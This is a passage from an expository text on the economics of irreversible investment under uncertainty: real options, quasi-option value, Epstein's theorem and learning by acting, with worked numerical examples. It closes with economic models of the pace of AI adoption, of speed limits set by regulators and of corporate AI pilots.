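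A higher interest rate also raises the threshold for investing. In standard models, a higher rate discourages investment by reducing the present value of future income. Here, with the payout rate held fixed, it does so by making it cheaper to pay the cost later. If the interest rate rises from 4 to 8 per cent, the threshold at 20 per cent volatility rises from 2 to about 2.8 times the cost.

Geometric Brownian motion is a simplification. If a factory can stop production when prices are low, its value does not follow geometric Brownian motion, even if the price of its product does. Pindyck therefore also works out a version in which the price varies and the firm can stop and restart production for free. The project costs $100 and produces one unit a year at a running cost of $10, and both rates are 4 per cent. If the price never changes, the firm should invest at $14, which covers the running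 cost and the interest. At a volatility of 20 per cent the threshold price is $23.80, and at 40 per cent it is $34.90. Pindyck also shows how to adapt the equations to prices that drift back towards the cost of production, as some do, though solving them then usually requires a computer.

The hedging argument requires a traded asset whose price moves exactly with the project's value. There may be no such asset for a new product unlike any existing one. A firm can still solve the problem with a discount rate it chooses itself, but Pindyck points out that no theory then determines the correct rate without assumptions about attitudes to risk. The formula also assumes that σ is known, and a firm that does not know it faces a different problem.

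Many projects also take years to complete. Pindyck and Saman Majd studied a firm that can stop and restart construction at any time but can spend only a limited amount each year. The slower the construction, the more valuable the finished project must be before the firm should continue, because more can change before the project is ready.

### Slow to enter and slow to leave

Leaving a market can be as hard to undo as entering it. A firm that closes a plant may have to pay severance or clean up the site, and would have to pay again to return. In 1989, Dixit studied a firm that pays a sum k to enter a market and a sum l to leave it. While in the market, it produces one unit a year at a running cost w. If the price never varied, the firm should enter when the price is above w plus the yearly interest on k, and leave when it is below w minus the yearly interest on l.

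Uncertainty pushes these two prices further apart, because the firm should wait before entering in case the price falls, and before leaving in case it recovers. Suppose entry costs $100, leaving is free, the running cost is $10, and both rates are 4 per cent. Without uncertainty, the firm enters above $14 and leaves below $10. With a volatility of 20 per cent, Dixit's model gives an entry price of about $25 and an exit price of about $6. At any price in between, firms neither enter nor leave, so one cannot tell from the price alone how many should be producing.

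Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. Pindyck reports that Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz found it in a 1985 study of mining. A closed mine can flood or cave in unless the owner pays to maintain it, and reopening it also costs money. The owner may therefore keep an unprofitable mine running, or leave a closed mine shut when it could make a profit. Many copper mines that opened in the 1970s, when prices were high, were still working in the mid-1980s, although the real price of copper was then at its lowest since the Great Depression. Their output pushed the price down further.

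The American trade deficit persisted after the dollar fell in the 1980s. In a second 1989 paper, Dixit modelled Japanese firms that pay a sunk cost to enter the American market. A strong dollar draws them in, but they stay when it falls back to its old level. The model is consistent with the persistent deficit, but other causes could also have kept it high.

Pindyck concluded that stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates. A firm that expects the government to withdraw a subsidy soon or change the rules has another reason to wait.

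### Two option values for one factory

The real-options literature measures the gain from being able to wait by the Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV), while environmental economists use quasi-option value (QOV). *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) relates the two measures. It gives one decision rule that compares the NPV with the sum of the QOV and the simple option value (SOV), and another based on the DPOV. Under the second rule, a decision maker postpones if the DPOV is positive. If it is zero, they act now if the NPV is positive and never act otherwise.

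The table applies both rules to the widget factory at four different costs.

| Cost of factory | NPV | QOV | SOV | QOV + SOV | DPOV | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $500 | $23 | $455 | $477 | $0 | Build now |
| $800 | $300 | $114 | $273 | $386 | $86 | Wait |
| $1,200 | −$100 | $205 | $0 | $205 | $205 | Wait |
| $1,700 | −$600 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Never build |

When the NPV is positive and waiting is better than building, the DPOV is QOV + SOV − NPV. In the second row that is 114 + 273 − 300 = $87, or $86 using unrounded figures. The DPOV is zero when building now is at least as good as waiting.

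The third row shows why people have taken the two measures to be the same. If the factory costs $1,200, a firm facing a now-or-never choice would not build, and neither would a firm that could build next year without seeing the price first. All the gain from being able to wait then comes from seeing the price, so the QOV and the DPOV are both $205.

Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are always formally equivalent, and published the argument in 2000. He hoped to give environmental economists a "license" to use the much larger body of results in Dixit and Pindyck's book. In Dixit and Pindyck's calculation, a firm that passes up a now-or-never investment gets nothing. Fisher replaced that zero with the value of holding back in the first period and then choosing on the basis of averages. He subtracted the value of this now-or-never choice from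 the value of the choice with learning, and cancelled the first-period benefits on the grounds that they were the same in both. This left the formula for quasi-option value.

However, the first-period benefits are the same only if the firm would wait whether or not it expects news. When the factory costs $800, the firm should wait if it expects news but build now if it does not. Fisher's own expressions then give $386 − $300 = $86, while the formula he arrived at gives $114.

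Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in Fisher's proof. They divided the DPOV into the QOV and a postponement value, which is what the firm would gain or lose by delaying if it learned nothing. For the $800 factory, the postponement value is the $27 loss from delay. *Resource and Energy Economics*, which had published Fisher's article, published their correction in 2005. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, Fisher conceded the point that year.

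In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) found that Fisher had overlooked projects that a firm would start at once if it expected no news, such as the $800 factory. Mensink and Requate had considered only those projects, so they missed the ones for which the DPOV and QOV can be equal, such as the $1,200 factory. Even for these, the two values are equal only if the chance to invest later without news is worth nothing. If a project would lose money today but will probably be profitable next year, the SOV is positive and the DPOV is larger than the QOV.

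The 2015 finance paper recommends using only the DPOV. It objects that the QOV does not depend on this year's sales, which the firm loses by waiting, and that the QOV needs a fixed date for the later decision, while many rights to invest, including the one in McDonald and Siegel's model, never expire. Both objections are fair if the question is whether to invest now. Traeger agrees that the DPOV is the simpler guide to that decision, but finds the QOV and SOV more informative about why waiting is worthwhile, because they separate the gain from learning from the value of a delayed project. The QOV is also the right measure for a firm that must wait.

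## When expecting to learn does not favour restraint

The result that Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, published in 1974 holds for permanent, all-or-nothing choices, including those where benefits rise in proportion to the area developed. In these cases, a planner who has already committed cannot use new information.

Many choices are matters of degree, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit or how much capital to buy. Someone who has made a partial commitment still has decisions to make, so new information is still useful. If each extra unit brings less benefit or more damage than the one before, that information can be worth more to someone who has committed a lot than to someone who has committed little. In that case, expecting to learn is a reason to commit more.

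### A pesticide that may be harmful

Suppose a farming district can use a pesticide in each of two periods. Using u units in a period brings a benefit of 10u − u²/2. The pesticide collects in the groundwater, and nobody can remove it. It is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. If it is harmful, the damage after the second period is half the square of the total used in both periods.

If the district will learn nothing, its best plan is to use 5 units in each period. The benefits are 75 and the expected damage is 25, for a net benefit of 50. One more unit today would add about 5 to the benefits and about 5 to the expected damage (10 if the pesticide is harmful), so there is no gain in using more or less.

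Now suppose scientists will find out before the second period whether the pesticide is harmful. If it is harmless, the district will use 10 units in that period. If it is harmful, a district that has already used 5 units will use only 2.5 more. The total in that case is 7.5 instead of 10, so an extra unit today would add about 7.5 to the damage, or 3.75 on average over the two cases. That is less than the extra unit's benefit of 5, so the district should use more today. Its best plan is to use 6 units now, then 10 if the pesticide is harmless and 2 if it is harmful.

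| Units used today | Expected total without news | Expected total with news | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 59.4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 12.0 |

The news is worth more to a district that has used more, because that district gains more from knowing when to cut back.

The pesticide's permanence makes no difference here because the district never wants to remove any. It matters if the damage is four times as large. Without news, the district then uses 2 units in each period. With news, it uses about 3.3 today, and none later if the pesticide turns out to be harmful. If it could also remove pesticide, at a cost given by the same benefit formula, it would use about 4.3 today. Irreversibility therefore reduces today's use by about one unit, but the prospect of news still raises it above 2.

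Alistair and David Ulph found the same effect in a 1997 model of global warming with quadratic benefits and damages, in which learning raises emissions today. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, confirmed this but showed that it depends on the shape of the benefit and damage functions. With suitable logarithmic functions learning has no effect, and with suitable square-root functions it lowers emissions today.

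### Epstein's theorem

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general test. His decision-maker chooses how much to commit, sees a signal, revises the probabilities, and then chooses again. He compared the first choice under two signals, one more informative than the other, with the same initial probabilities.

He used the statistician David Blackwell's definition of "more informative". One signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their aims and options, would do at least as well with it. Equivalently, adding random errors to the better signal can reproduce the poorer one. For example, if a study is right 80 per cent of the time, reversing one in six of its answers at random reduces that to 70 per cent. The better signal also spreads beliefs further around the same average. If the forest has an even chance of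 being valuable, the better study will move that chance to 80 or 20 per cent, and the poorer one to 70 or 30 per cent. Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this way, because each is better for some decisions.

Let a be the amount committed today and p the beliefs held after the signal. J(a, p) is the most that the decision-maker can then expect from the future. Its slope, Jₐ, is the effect on that future of committing one more unit today. Assuming that J is smooth and concave in a, and that there is a single best choice, Epstein proved that:

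- if Jₐ is concave in p, a more informative signal never raises the best commitment today
- if Jₐ is convex in p, a more informative signal never lowers it
- if Jₐ is neither, a more informative signal raises it for some initial probabilities and signals and lowers it for others

Before the signal arrives, the decision-maker averages Jₐ over the beliefs they might come to hold. A more informative signal spreads those beliefs out. By Jensen's inequality, this raises the average if Jₐ is convex in beliefs, making an extra unit today more attractive, and lowers it if Jₐ is concave, making the extra unit less attractive.

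For a district that has used 5 units of pesticide, Jₐ is −15p/(1 + p), where p is the chance that the pesticide is harmful. This is 0 if the pesticide is certainly harmless, −5 at even odds and −7.5 if it is certainly harmful. If the district starts at even odds but will learn for certain whether the pesticide is harmful, the average is −3.75 instead of −5. Jₐ is convex in p, so the district uses more pesticide when it expects to learn.

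Epstein also described a planner who can permanently turn any share of some farmland into highway in either of two periods. Benefits add up over the periods, and each extra hectare of either use brings less than the one before. Paving one more hectare today causes no loss in the second period if the planner would want it paved by then anyway. Otherwise, it causes an expected loss from having too little farmland. Jₐ is therefore the smaller of zero and a linear function of p, which makes it concave, so the planner paves less if more informative news is coming. Mäler's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002) gives a similar proof for development in general.

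The 1974 result thus extends to choices about how much to do, if today's choice affects the future only by limiting what the planner can do later. Paved land cannot become farmland again, but the benefit of a given mix of farms and highways does not depend on when the planner built the highways. With the pesticide, today's use also determines how much harm each later unit does.

### Prudence against risk aversion

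*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines whether economics supports the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. In the model, a risk-averse society consumes a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage is proportional to the amount that has built up, and it reduces what the society can consume in the second period. Scientists will learn more about the toxicity before then.

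The prospect of news has two opposing effects on how much this society consumes now. The society expects to be better off because it will choose better later, so it worries less about the future and consumes more. But it will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, which makes its exposure to the remaining risk more variable. If it responds to future risk by setting more aside, this second effect leads it to consume less.

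Two measures of the utility function v determine which effect is larger. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, sets the size of the wealth effect. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly future risk leads people to save, and sets the size of the precautionary effect. Gollier and colleagues proved that when the risk is small, or the unknown quantity has only two possible values, better information reduces consumption today if and only if P is at least 2A at every level of consumption.

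This has a simple form if relative risk aversion is constant, which means that people would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid a given percentage risk, however rich they are. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is γ and consumption is c, then A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so P is greater than 2A only if γ is below 1. Better information therefore lowers consumption today if γ is below 1 and raises it if γ is above 1. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and information has no effect on consumption today. With these utility functions, the result also holds for large risks.

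Constant relative risk aversion belongs to a wider family of utility functions in which the inverse of A is linear in consumption. Within that family, a similar condition determines whether better information raises or lowers consumption today, whatever the risk. For any utility function outside the family, better information raises consumption today under some risks and lowers it under others.

Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not show which case applies. They also suggest that climate models may have found little effect from learning because many assume logarithmic utility.

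These results assume that the society can remove the toxic substance later. If it cannot, better information still lowers consumption today when P is at least 2A, provided that the utility function belongs to the family above, the risk is small, or the risk has only two possible values. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, a signal that moves the odds from even to 70 or 30 per cent cuts consumption today from 10 units to 4 if removal is possible, and to less than 2 if it is not. With γ = 2 and no removal, more information lowers consumption over one range and raises it over another, because the irreversibility effect and the precautionary effect act in opposite directions.

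Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The effect may indeed still hold in a particular problem when a condition fails, as it does over part of the range in the γ = 2 simulation. But Epstein's theorem implies that better information cannot lower today's commitment if Jₐ is convex. The reversal for γ above 1 is therefore real when irreversibility does not limit later choices.

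### Willingness to shift consumption over time

Epstein found a similar reversal in a problem about saving. A person divides their wealth among three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return, and savings from the second earn an uncertain one. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, they learn something about the uncertain return. Spending is irreversible because people can't save money they have already spent.

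The prospect of news gives the person a reason to save more in the first period, to have more to invest if the news is good. It also makes the person better off on average, which is a reason to spend more now. With constant relative risk aversion, saving rises if the coefficient is below 1 and falls if it is above 1.

In the standard theory, that coefficient also determines how willing people are to move consumption between periods in return for a gain. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which here is one divided by the coefficient. To find out whether risk aversion or the elasticity is responsible, Narain and colleagues simulated the saving problem with preferences that let the two vary separately. Learning reduced saving only when the elasticity was below 1, and it could do so whether risk aversion was high or low. *The Irreversibility Effect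 Revisited* also identifies a low elasticity as a cause of failure.

Narain and colleagues call this a somewhat special case, because analysts usually just add up an investment's discounted benefits over time. That is reasonable for a single project that is small relative to national income. It is less convincing for decisions that affect a whole society's consumption, since every standard model with a coefficient above 1 has an elasticity below 1.

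### What counts as flexible

In 1984, Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy tried to state the result in terms of flexibility, which they measured by the set of later positions one can still reach at a given cost. Their idea was that better information should favour the more flexible position.

A firm's choice of capital shows why this is hard to apply. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm must order machines now but can hire workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. Suppose its output is the fourth root of its capital multiplied by the square root of its labour. If it hires the best number of workers, its expected profit before paying for the machines is proportional to the square of the price it expects when hiring. Suppose the price is equally likely to be $50 or $150. A firm that hires before learning the price expects $100, and the square of that is 10,000. A firm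 that hires after learning the price gets an average square of 12,500. The same number of machines is therefore worth a quarter more to the second firm, and it should order about 56 per cent more of them, even though it can never sell them.

For a common class of production functions, Epstein's condition depends on how easily workers can replace machines. If workers can replace them easily enough, the prospect of news reduces the number of machines ordered; otherwise, it increases the number. Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect holds in both cases, because the most flexible amount of capital is the one that allows the widest range of output. That amount is small when workers replace machines easily and large when they do not. On this definition, the prospect of news favours flexibility, but this no longer supports the advice to commit less, since the flexible choice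 may be to buy more machines.

Salanié and Treich offer a different explanation. They argue that learning favours choices that increase the losses from later mistakes, because a decision-maker who will be well informed expects to make fewer of them. A firm with many machines loses more by hiring the wrong number of workers than a firm with few, so it gains more from knowing the price. Such choices can look less flexible, whereas Jones and Ostroy suggested that learning favours flexibility.

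Even if today's choice does nothing except limit later ones, expecting to learn can fail to favour restraint when benefits have more than one peak. Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1984 that it does favour restraint if the total value of today's choice, including the best use of what remains, is strictly quasi-concave. For a single quantity, this roughly means that the value rises to one peak and then falls, with no flat stretches.

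Their counterexample has a planner who decides how much land to keep for the second period. In one state of the world, using more land is always better. In the other, the benefit peaks at about 3 units, falls to zero at about 6 and reaches an equally high peak at about 9. With about 9 units, using all the land is best in both states, so news about the state is worthless. The planner keeps about 8.9 units if no news is coming and only 7.9 if it is. If the benefit stayed at zero instead of reaching a second peak, the planner would keep 7.9 units in either case. The effect would then hold even though the condition still fails, so the condition is not necessary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more direct condition, that the value of information rises with flexibility, which fails in the counterexample.

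### Limits that can be crossed at a cost

The 1974 models treat the cost of reversing development as infinite. Mäler examined what happens if a planner can restore developed land at a fixed cost per hectare, and found that no general rule holds. Suppose restoring a hectare costs 6, and the planner is sure to regret developing it, with equally likely losses of 2 or 10 if it stays developed. Without news of which loss they face, the expected cost is 6 whether they restore it or not. With news, they restore it only if the loss would be 10, so the expected cost falls to 4, and the prospect of news is a reason to develop the hectare now.

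Suppose instead that a developed hectare will bring either a gain of 5 or a loss of 4 in the second period. Without news, the planner would develop it by then anyway, so developing it early loses nothing in that period. With news, the planner will regret having developed it half the time, at an expected loss of 2, so the prospect of news is now a reason to hold back.

Salanié and Treich found the same problem when the cost of changing course rises smoothly instead of starting at a fixed rate. In a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest example with such costs, the effect of learning depends on the third derivatives of the cost function, which measure how quickly its curvature changes and which few planners could estimate.

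Their general theorem explains why clear answers are rare. The effect of learning on the earlier choice has a predictable direction for all beliefs and signals only if one can re-express the later choice so that its best version depends on beliefs but not on the earlier choice. This is possible whenever the unknown quantity enters the payoff in direct proportion, as the damage does in the pesticide example. For most other payoff functions, the direction depends on the particular beliefs and signals. When the condition holds, a second calculation gives the direction, which can be towards more or less commitment.

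### A checklist

These questions show whether expecting to learn favours restraint in a given problem.

1. Will the news arrive whatever one does now? If it depends on acting, these results do not apply.
2. Could the news change a later decision? If not, it has no bearing on today's.
3. Is the choice all-or-nothing and permanent? If so, expecting news can only favour restraint, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. The same is true if benefits rise in proportion to the amount committed and the planner cares about averages.
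4. If the choice is a matter of degree, does it affect the future only by setting a limit that nobody can cross? If so, the effect still holds, provided that benefits add up over time and each extra unit brings less than the one before.
5. Can people cross the limit at a cost? If so, the effect may go either way.
6. Does today's choice also change later benefits or damages, as with accumulating pollution or capital that makes workers more productive? If so, the shape of the curves decides. Quadratic benefits and damages favour more use today. In the toxic-good model with constant relative risk aversion, a coefficient below 1 favours restraint and a coefficient above 1 favours more use, unless irreversibility limits later choices.
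7. If none of this settles the matter, how does the value of the news change with the amount committed today? If it falls steadily, expecting news favours restraint, and if it rises steadily, expecting news favours committing more. If it does neither, one has to work out the best choice with and without the news.

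## Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Arrow and Fisher's result depends on the planner learning what the wild land is worth whether or not anyone builds on it. If the planner can learn only by developing some of the land, waiting keeps the choice open but provides no information that could improve it.

Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, raised this objection early. Graham-Tomasi explains it with the example of oil under a wilderness. Learning how much oil there is requires drilling, which develops part of the wilderness. He accepts that this undermines the classic result, but adds that in many cases people learn more by conserving, which strengthens the result. Both may be true of the same tract, since drilling shows how much oil there is and conserving the forest lets botanists study its plants. Graham-Tomasi also points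 out that how much people learn depends on what they spend on research, so they may learn little by waiting if nobody funds it.

### A trial before the factory

Suppose the widget is a new product. It will sell for $100 in its first year, and after that for either $150 or $50 forever, with equal odds, depending on whether buyers like it. Nobody can tell which until somebody has sold widgets for a year. The factory still costs $800 and the interest rate is still 10 per cent.

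Building at once is worth $300, as before. Waiting a year is now worth only $273, because the firm would know no more at the end of it, so the firm should build rather than wait. But it may also be able to buy a small machine, sell a few widgets for a year and then resell the machine. It would then see the price and could build the factory only if the price is high. If the trial costs $40 overall in today's money, this plan is worth $386 less $40, or $346.

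| Plan | Factory costs $800 | Factory costs $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once | $300 | −$100 |
| Wait a year, then decide without news | $273 | $0 |
| Run the trial, then decide | $346 | $165 |

For the $800 factory, the firm should pay up to $114 for the trial if its only alternative is to wait, and up to $86 if it could also build at once. These amounts are the quasi-option value (QOV) and the Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV) from the original example.

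The trial has to be informative as well as cheap. If it predicted the right price only four times in five, the firm would still build after a good result and not after a bad one, but this plan would be worth about $246, less than building at once. A small trial can mislead if the first few buyers are unlike the rest.

### Paying for news in stages

Many research projects consist of a long series of such trials. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects in which the sponsor pays for one stage at a time, learns something about the final benefit from each stage, and can stop at any point. The sponsor receives the benefit only after completing every stage. They assumed that the uncertain benefit follows a bell curve, whose spread shrinks in proportion to the cost still to be paid. The sponsor should then continue as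 long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where C is the expected cost of finishing, μ is the current estimate of the final benefit, and Y is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread as the benefit. If there is no uncertainty, this is the ordinary rule that the benefit must cover the cost. As the spread grows, the sponsor should accept a lower μ. Once the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, it can be right to continue even if the expected final benefit is negative before counting any costs. The sponsor would stop before ever collecting a negative benefit, and the next stage may show that the project is much better than it looked.

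In the real-options model of McDonald and Siegel, by contrast, greater uncertainty makes a firm wait for a higher project value. The difference comes from the source of the information. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* separates the two sources within a single project. A firm learns how much time, effort and material the work will take only by doing it, while the prices of labour and materials change whatever the firm does. Pindyck finds that the two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects on the decision to invest.

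In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981) applied the staged approach to making liquid fuel from coal. American policymakers had been debating a crash programme to build a large industry, and cost estimates ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. Weitzman and colleagues thought the government should ask only whether the fuel looked promising enough to investigate further. In their base case, $10 billion of subsidies would reduce the standard deviation of the estimated cost by $10 a barrel, and a successful industry would produce a million barrels a day. Under these assumptions, the government should begin funding even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil.

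They found only one argument for a subsidy truly convincing. A firm that builds the first plant pays for knowledge that the whole industry can use, so private firms may do too little of this kind of learning. Their model leaves out when to start, so it does not compare the programme with waiting for news from elsewhere.

### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms from a new technology may also appear only when people use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. The benefit of AI is proportional to its adoption, but if AI turns out to be harmful, the damage is larger than the benefit. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner discovers this in the first period equals the share adopted, so adopting 30 per cent gives a 30 per cent chance. If no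 harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1, and damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who will learn nothing should adopt AI fully if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent, and otherwise not at all.

Now suppose the planner learns from use and can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. If the chance of harm is p, full adoption is worth 1 − 4p in the first period and 0.9 × (1 − p) in the second, since the planner will keep AI only if it is safe. The total is positive for any p up to about 39 per cent. Between 25 and 39 per cent, the planner expects a loss in the first period and accepts it to learn whether AI is safe.

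If adoption is irreversible, the planner can later add to first-period adoption but cannot reduce it. The table gives the best first-period adoption in each case. In the last column, the planner learns from laboratory research, which has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a harm regardless of how widely people use AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No news | News from use, reversible | News from use, irreversible | News from the laboratory, irreversible |
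|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

These figures come from the model's payoffs, because several of the bounds printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript do not follow from them.

If adoption is reversible, learning from use never slows it and sometimes speeds it up. If adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what the planner already believes. At 20 per cent, the planner would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but adopts only partly when use brings news. At 27 per cent, the planner would otherwise not adopt at all, but adopts some AI in order to learn. The range in which learning favours more adoption is much narrower than in the reversible case, ending at about 29 per cent instead of 39.

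Learning from laboratory tests leaves first-period adoption unchanged if the planner can withdraw AI later, and favours delay if not. Gans uses it to represent the assumption, in Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model of regulating new technologies, that information arrives with time alone. Whether this assumption fits depends on the type of harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well when the thing tested behaves the same way outside, as drugs and building materials do. He doubts that they can reveal how people will adapt to a technology. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once it is in general use.

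The argument for rapid adoption also relies on learning being proportional to use. If adopting 1 per cent revealed a harm almost as reliably as adopting 100 per cent, a planner who thought AI probably not worth its risks would run only the small trial. The planner must also be able to reverse the damage as well as withdraw the system. Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and sets catastrophic risks aside. If a harm continues after the planner withdraws the AI that caused it, the table's reversible column does not apply.

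### A cap on the rate of scaling

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by acting and by waiting, and a firm whose interests differ from society's chooses the speed. In each period, the firm decides how far, if at all, to raise the level of a technology, meaning how widely to deploy it or how far to develop it, and it can never lower that level.

People learn about a technology both when its use expands and as time passes at the same level of use. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a technology for many years, in which case neither a brief large release nor a long small trial would reveal it.

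The technology is either good or bad. If it is good, society gains more at higher levels, and if it is bad, society loses more. The firm gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does, perhaps because it keeps the profits and pays for only part of the damage. The regulator does not know how far the firm's interests differ from society's or what the firm has privately discovered.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would raise the level if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. That path becomes a cap on the firm, which pays no tax below it. The regulator adjusts how fast the cap rises as news arrives, whether from scaling up or from the passage of time.

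A one-period example shows why it is safe to let the firm go slower than the cap. Suppose that moving up to the cap would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad, and that public evidence puts the chance that it is bad at 40 per cent. The firm would gain 10 or lose only 5, so it holds back only if it thinks the chance that the technology is bad is above two-thirds. If it has no private information, it moves up to the cap, and society expects to gain 2. If its own tests are equally likely to raise the estimate to 70 per cent or lower it to 10 per cent, it holds back in the first case and goes ahead in the second, and society's expected gain before the tests is 4.

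A firm that cares too little about harm will hold back only when the evidence of harm is strong, so society benefits from its restraint even more than the firm does. Most of Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof extends this result to many periods, when a firm may also go slowly to keep its options open. The cap therefore gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours gains over losses. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator does not, and the regulator can then do no better than choose the path itself.

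Other rules can match that guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of these rules, only the speed limit is time-consistent if the technology has a finite number of levels. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator will never want to replace the rest of it with another that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. The regulator can therefore be expected to keep to the speed limit without committing to it in advance.

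The results depend on several assumptions:

- there is one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it obeys the cap
- the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator
- the firm favours gains over losses at least as much as society does, since a cap cannot speed up a firm that is too cautious
- the regulator can observe the level of the technology and stop the firm from exceeding the cap
- the technology is simply good or bad, and raising its level always helps in the first case and always hurts in the second

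In an extension, a bad technology may become good over time as researchers and institutions find ways to reduce its harms, though this is less likely at higher levels. A speed limit then allows time for this work as well as for learning, and both theorems still hold.

Judging a rule by its worst case is a demanding standard, and a regulator with reliable odds on what firms know might do better on average with a different rule. The theorems also do not show how fast the cap should rise, which depends on how much people would learn at each level and date. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, along with who should decide and how to enforce the limit, to democratic deliberation.

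### Pilots while the technology improves

A business deciding whether to adopt AI may worry less about harm than about buying a system that will soon be outdated. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. In the second period, the firm sees how good the best available AI has become. The firm's earnings equal its own capability multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses.

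A firm that fully deploys AI pays a sunk cost. It earns money at once and learns something, but its installed system captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and earns nothing, but it raises the firm's capability before the firm decides whether to deploy in the second period. Waiting costs nothing but does not raise the firm's capability. The firm therefore gets news about the quality of AI as time passes, but has to act to build its own capability.

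If k is the firm's present capability and d is what it would learn from full deployment, faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now when

k × (chance that deploying later will be profitable) > ρ × (k + d)

The left side is proportional to what a small improvement in future AI adds to the value of waiting, and the right side is proportional to what it adds to the value of deploying now. The condition for a pilot is the same, except that the capability on the left includes what is learned from the pilot, both where it appears in front of the brackets and where it affects the chance that later deployment is worthwhile.

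In Tewari's illustration, k is 0.8, d is 0.2, and the pilot adds 0.4 to the firm's capability. If the installed system captures a fifth of later improvements, faster progress favours waiting over deploying whenever the chance of profitable deployment later is above 25 per cent. If it captures four-fifths, faster progress can never favour waiting over deploying, but it can favour a pilot if the chance of profitable deployment later is above two-thirds. The next table gives Tewari's values for a system that captures a fifth, with the quality of today's AI set to 1.

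| Expected quality of AI in the second period | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster expected progress turns immediate deployment from a loss into a small gain, so a firm comparing it only with never deploying would go ahead. But the pilot gains far more. In the first row, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and be the best choice if the system captured four-fifths of later improvements.

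Bernanke's bad news principle does not hold here, because a firm that installs AI now misses part of the good news. The prospect of better AI is therefore a reason to wait, unless the installed system would receive every improvement.

Tewari finds that a pilot is better than waiting only if it costs no more than the expected increase in the value of the later decision. A polished demonstration fails this test if it teaches the firm nothing it can use with the next system. The model assumes that the firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, that systems able to absorb later improvements cost no more than others, and that no competitor gains while the firm waits. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real firms. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject.

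## Investing when the probabilities are unknown

The decision-makers discussed so far could all assign probabilities to what might happen. The widget firm knows that the price is as likely to rise as to fall, and the firm in McDonald and Siegel's model knows how fast its project's value grows on average. A firm with a new kind of product may have no records from which to estimate such figures. Economists have therefore studied how a firm should time an irreversible investment when it can give only a range of probabilities, a situation they call ambiguity. In the best-known model, ambiguity makes the firm wait longer, as risk does, but it lowers the value of the opportunity, whereas risk raises it. Other models find that ambiguity can bring investment forward.

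### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment that shows how people treat unknown odds. In the version in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004), one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose the urn with known contents when offered a prize for drawing a red ball, and they choose the same urn when the prize is for a black ball.

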